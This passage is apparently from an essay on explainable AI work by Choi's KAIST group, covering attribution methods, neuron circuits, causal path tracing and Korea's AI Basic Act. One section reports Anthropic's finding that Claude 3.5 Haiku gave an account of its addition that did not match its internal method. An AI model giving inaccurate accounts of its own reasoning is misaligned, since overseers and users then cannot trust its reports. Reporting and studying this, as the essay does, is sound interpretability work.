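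Other researchers also want to repair the Shapley value. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe (2025) argued that current SHAP scores can mislead the people who rely on them, and proposed a new definition. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the Shapley value's unreliable rankings to a different property, its linearity. A bank that promises customers "the reasons" for a score is therefore choosing among definitions that can rank those reasons differently.

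### Three tests of an explanation

PnPXAI, the open-source framework from Choi's centre, is meant to help users make that choice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, a paper Choi co-authored, explain how it scores the candidates:

- Correctness is another name for faithfulness.
- Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Compactness means that the explanation is short.

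To test correctness, the tool can remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes more than when it removes the lowest-ranked ones. This test is sensible, but a photograph with patches blanked out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the strange picture. The other two tests, continuity and compactness, mean little on their own, because a useless explanation citing "income" for every customer would pass both perfectly.

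The tests come from a list of twelve properties that other researchers had compiled. Kim and colleagues reasonably left out the properties that require human judgement, because people can prefer an explanation that misdescribes the model. A high score therefore doesn't show that a hospital's doctors will understand an explanation or make better decisions with it.

The researchers also tried PnPXAI on kidney injury, using a different network and records from intensive care patients. They checked whether four explanation methods ranked known medical markers among the top five inputs. All four included creatinine and a related measure of kidney function, but only two included blood urea nitrogen, another standard marker. Agreement with a textbook is reassuring, but if a model relied on a shortcut, an accurate explanation would disagree with the textbook.

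In a survey about the tool, 31 developers and researchers rated its main features at about 4 out of 5. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods, 70 per cent said that the explanations were difficult to trust. Fewer said that they were difficult to understand or that a suitable method was difficult to find.

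## What changed after generative AI arrived, 2023 to 2026

Choi's reason for wanting explanations hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 he spoke to more than 130 heads of smaller companies at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry. According to the Asia Business Daily's *KCCI Expert Lecture on AI Utilization Strategy Development for SMEs*, he wanted them to look beyond ChatGPT to uses such as forecasting soybean yields from satellite images. His example of unexplained AI was the Go program AlphaGo, which could not give reasons for its brilliant moves. The newspaper added that explainable AI "dramatically" improves accuracy. That is too strong, because an explanation doesn't change a prediction by itself, though it can help engineers find and fix a fault.

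In December 2025 Choi opened a series of public lectures at KAIST. KAIST (2025) said his talk was about the military, finance, personnel decisions and self-driving cars, where errors can seriously harm users and businesses, and called explainable AI essential to safe and trustworthy systems. Choi had made this argument before, usually with the same examples except for personnel decisions.

Two of the programme's five days were about the mechanistic interpretability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Choi was making the same case as in 2018, but his group was trying to explain different systems with different methods.

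### Why the older methods did not carry over

In October 2023 Choi and 18 other researchers published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic et al., 2023), a manifesto of 27 open problems in their field. They wrote that explanation methods had mostly dealt with models that output a category or a number, and argued that generative models needed completely new approaches.

The bank's network from the earlier example outputs one number, 0.31, and an attribution divides that number among its inputs. A chatbot that writes 200 words makes a few hundred choices in a row, each depending on the question and everything it has written so far. An attribution method can score the input for any one of those choices. But a patient wants to know why the answer recommends surgery, and the recommendation may not depend on any single word. The scores may also point to an earlier sentence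 of the answer, which then needs explaining too.

Looking at single neurons does not solve this. Longo and colleagues noted that one neuron in a generative model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more features than it has neurons. They considered mechanistic interpretability promising but said its successes so far were on small models and toy problems. Early results from image models suggested that larger networks were no easier to interpret.

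The manifesto is more cautious than Choi's own lectures. Choi said in his 2022 slides that AI products have to explain their decisions to win trust. Longo and colleagues wrote that "XAI alone is not enough for trustworthiness", and that explaining a decision may not be worth the effort if the model is inaccurate, unlawful or unfair. They also warned that advanced systems might use concepts that people do not have, so an explanation could sound plausible but be detached from reality. They proposed making someone legally accountable for how critical systems perform, and insisting on falsifiable explanations, which a test could prove wrong.

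The text has 19 signatories, so nobody can attribute every sentence to Choi, but he signed it and presented it in his 2025 keynote. It is also compatible with his December 2025 lecture, since something can be essential to trustworthy AI without being sufficient for it.

### From distorted pictures to language models

The keynote gave a short history of attempts to look inside neural networks. It began with Google's Deep Dream of 2015, which altered a picture step by step to activate chosen units more strongly, showing what they respond to. Researchers at MIT then matched units in image classifiers, and later in image generators, with things visible in the pictures. From 2021 the examples were mostly about transformers, the type of network that large language models use. One project traced a model's stored facts to its middle layers, at the point where it processes the last word of the fact's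 subject. The most recent examples came from Anthropic and included AI agents that use interpretability tools to investigate another model.

Choi was using this approach before ChatGPT was released. His 2020 lecture included analysis of internal units, and in 2021 his group published a method for finding and correcting the units in an image generator that produce artefacts, such as distorted parts of a picture. By 2025 the group was doing similar work on speech, editing the internal activity of a text-to-speech model to change the speed and pitch of a voice without retraining the model.

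Choi closed by asking whether researchers could do the same for language models: identify what their internal units do, find the units that malfunction, control them, and correct them without human-labelled examples.

These questions are harder for language than for pictures. A generated face with three eyes is obviously wrong, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, so researchers need to know the facts before they can look for the unit responsible. A unit that contributes to one false answer may also contribute to thousands of correct ones. Choi's example of bad behaviour was "making artifacts", which does not cover everything people worry about in a chatbot.

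### Linking neurons into circuits

The centre's most detailed result on internal structure, which the state's plug-and-play programme helped to fund, is about image classifiers. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, take a single picture and trace how neurons in successive layers build on one another:

1. They select the neurons whose response to this picture is in the top 1 per cent of their responses to all pictures. Each of these is the root of a possible circuit.
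2. They set a root to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls. A neuron's *sensitivity score* is its own fall divided by the sum of all the falls. A neuron that rises scores zero.
3. They keep the neurons with exceptionally high sensitivity scores.
4. For each of these, they compute a *semantic flow score*: of the pictures that activate the root most strongly, the share that also strongly activate the other neuron. They drop any neuron that scores below the average for its layer.
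5. They treat each remaining neuron as a new starting point and continue until no more neurons qualify.

Suppose that silencing a root lowers the activations of three neurons in the next layer by 6, 3 and 1, giving them sensitivity scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Perhaps only the first two scores are high enough. If the first neuron shares seven of the root's top ten pictures and the second shares none, the method links the root only to the first.

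The researchers found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard. They labelled three of them "sky", "flags" and "clock" after looking at the pictures that activated the neurons in each. They then tested whether such circuits matter by silencing them in several networks, using 100 pictures. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this lowered the average output score from 17.2 to 6.4, while silencing the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.1.

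KAIST's press release *How Does AI Think?* presented this kind of experiment as direct proof that a circuit recognises its concept. The experiment shows only that the network relies heavily on these neurons for its output. It did not test whether a network without the "clock" circuit could still detect clocks.

The semantic flow score also biases the method towards circuits that look sensible. A neuron that detects black, round objects may depend heavily on one that detects black, but the method can drop that link because different pictures activate the two neurons most strongly. Kwon and colleagues defend the filter as a way to remove spurious connections that would mislead people. But it also makes their user study less informative. More than 90 per cent of the 33 participants found the connections appropriate, but the method had already removed many of the odd ones.

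The circuits are most convincing as a tool for finding errors. ResNet-50 had misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. The score for the correct breed rose when the researchers turned off a circuit associated with soccer balls, and also when they doubled the activity of a circuit associated with the dog. This explanation meets the manifesto's standard of falsifiability because the score might not have changed.

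### When another path takes over

Kwon and colleagues silence one neuron at a time because testing every combination would take far too long. This can miss important neurons if a network has a backup. Suppose two paths through a language model can each produce the answer "Paris". If a researcher blocks either one, the other still produces "Paris", an effect researchers call self-repair. Both paths then look unimportant, although the model would fail without the pair. The two missed payments in the bank example caused the same problem for the Shapley value, since each could substitute for the other.

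Choi's group announced a method for dealing with it, causal path tracing, on 8 December 2026. Won Jo, one of his doctoral students, had presented an early version in the lecture series a year before. 구 (2026), in *“AI는 왜 엉뚱한 답을 할까”…KAIST, ‘판단 경로’ 찾았다*, reported that the method starts from a transformer's final output and works back towards the input, looking for the paths that caused the decision. It applies two tests together:

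- Changing the paths must change the decision.
- Keeping only those paths, without the influence of any others, must leave the decision as it was.

The method then looks for smaller sets of paths that produce the same decision, which also reduces the amount of computation.

Causal path tracing keeps only the selected paths and tests whether they reproduce the network's original decision. This goes further than the main experiment on concept circuits, because silencing a circuit can show that a network needs it, but not that it is enough to produce the output. On average, the selected paths alone reproduced the original decision 98.1 per cent of the time for language models and 96.4 per cent for image models, higher rates than those of the methods the researchers compared it with.

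These percentages measure faithfulness, meaning how often the selected paths reproduce the model's decision, right or wrong. If a model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the selected paths also give "Sydney", the method has succeeded. An engineer tracing the error needs paths that reproduce it. The percentages would be more informative alongside the size of the selected sets, because keeping every path would reproduce the model's decisions 100 per cent of the time, but 구 does not report that size.

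In the image models, the researchers also found paths that were active whenever the model recognised a certain kind of thing, such as dogs, birds, clothing or vehicles. Disabling the paths for one kind selectively lowered the model's accuracy on that kind. This partly answers Choi's keynote questions for image models, since the group found internal parts with a specific role and could switch them off. Choi described correcting a language model's mistakes as future work. According to 구, the method also needs testing on larger and more complex models before it is ready for practical use.

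Self-repair could make that step difficult. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 paper on circuits in transformers, argues that no single circuit found in an undamaged model can fully explain a model that repairs itself. Its method removes the main circuit and then looks for backup components, which had seemed unimportant but now matter. An engineer who uses causal path tracing to find and remove the path behind a wrong answer might see the same answer return through another path. A full explanation would have to include the backups as well as the path the model used.

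### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot's user can get an explanation much more easily, by asking for one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such answers can be trusted. Choi cited the paper in his keynote, and KAIST devoted a lecture to it that December.

The researchers replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute whose features are easier for people to interpret. They then drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the answer, removed the minor features and grouped those with related roles. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two routes running in parallel. One approximated the sum, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95.

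The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to add in its own way, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used.

The graphs describe the substitute rather than the model itself, and the researchers found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, one clear mismatch is enough to show that a fluent explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right.

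This matters for the Korean programme, whose second phase was to deliver explanations as written reports or in conversation. A language model could write a persuasive report for the ministries' AI loss adjuster without describing how the system decided to split the blame. The report might still be useful, just as carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that the answer is 95. A driver could check whether the cited facts are true and justify the result. But an investigator checking for bias against young drivers would have to examine the system itself.

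### Vertical AI and the duty to explain

In May 2025, at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology, Choi called explainable AI a technology and an industry through which Korea could contribute to the world. He favoured what he calls vertical AI, which specialises in one field such as finance or manufacturing, over trying to match American spending on general models. This fits his 2023 advice to company heads and the business of INEEJI.

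Explanations are also easier to produce and check when a model is specialised. A model that predicts the temperature of a furnace outputs a number, so the older attribution methods still work, and the engineers who receive the explanation know enough about furnaces to notice a strange reason. This advantage shrinks if a company builds its specialised system on a general language model, because the system then inherits the problems that the manifesto described.

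By November 2025 Choi was also linking explainability with regulation. He was the first-named organiser of a workshop at a computing conference in Seoul. In *Human-Centric AI*, written for the workshop, Choi, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote of an "urgent need for clear governance frameworks" and listed fairness and privacy alongside explainability as subjects for discussion.

Korea already had such a framework on the way. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, almost a year before Choi joined the government's AI strategy committee, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It places special duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes certain systems in health care, transport and public services, as well as systems that assess people for jobs or loans. Under Article 34, these companies must have a plan for explaining three things,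 as far as is technically feasible, and must carry it out:

- the final result
- the main criteria that the AI used to reach it
- an overview of the training data

Article 3 adds a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of those criteria, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

The Act allows companies to use a black box with a post-hoc explanation, even where an inherently interpretable model would work equally well. Rudin had proposed requiring the interpretable model in such cases. Because the Act requires explanations only as far as is technically feasible, a company with a very opaque model may owe less of an explanation than one with a simple model. Progress in research like Choi's should narrow that gap, because a company cannot easily claim that an explanation is infeasible once another company sells a tool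 that produces it.

Borrowers have more specific rights under older laws. Since 2020 the Credit Information Act has let people ask a lender to explain an automated credit assessment, including its main criteria. Since March 2024 the Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision about them, and refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this second law may not cover a decision if a human makes a real contribution to it.

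The Basic Act requires a company to tell users that a service relies on generative AI and to label what it produces. The Act's duty to explain applies only if the system also counts as high-impact. A chatbot that helps a bank decide on loans could come under Article 34, but one that tells a customer how to improve their credit score probably would not, even if the customer follows its advice.
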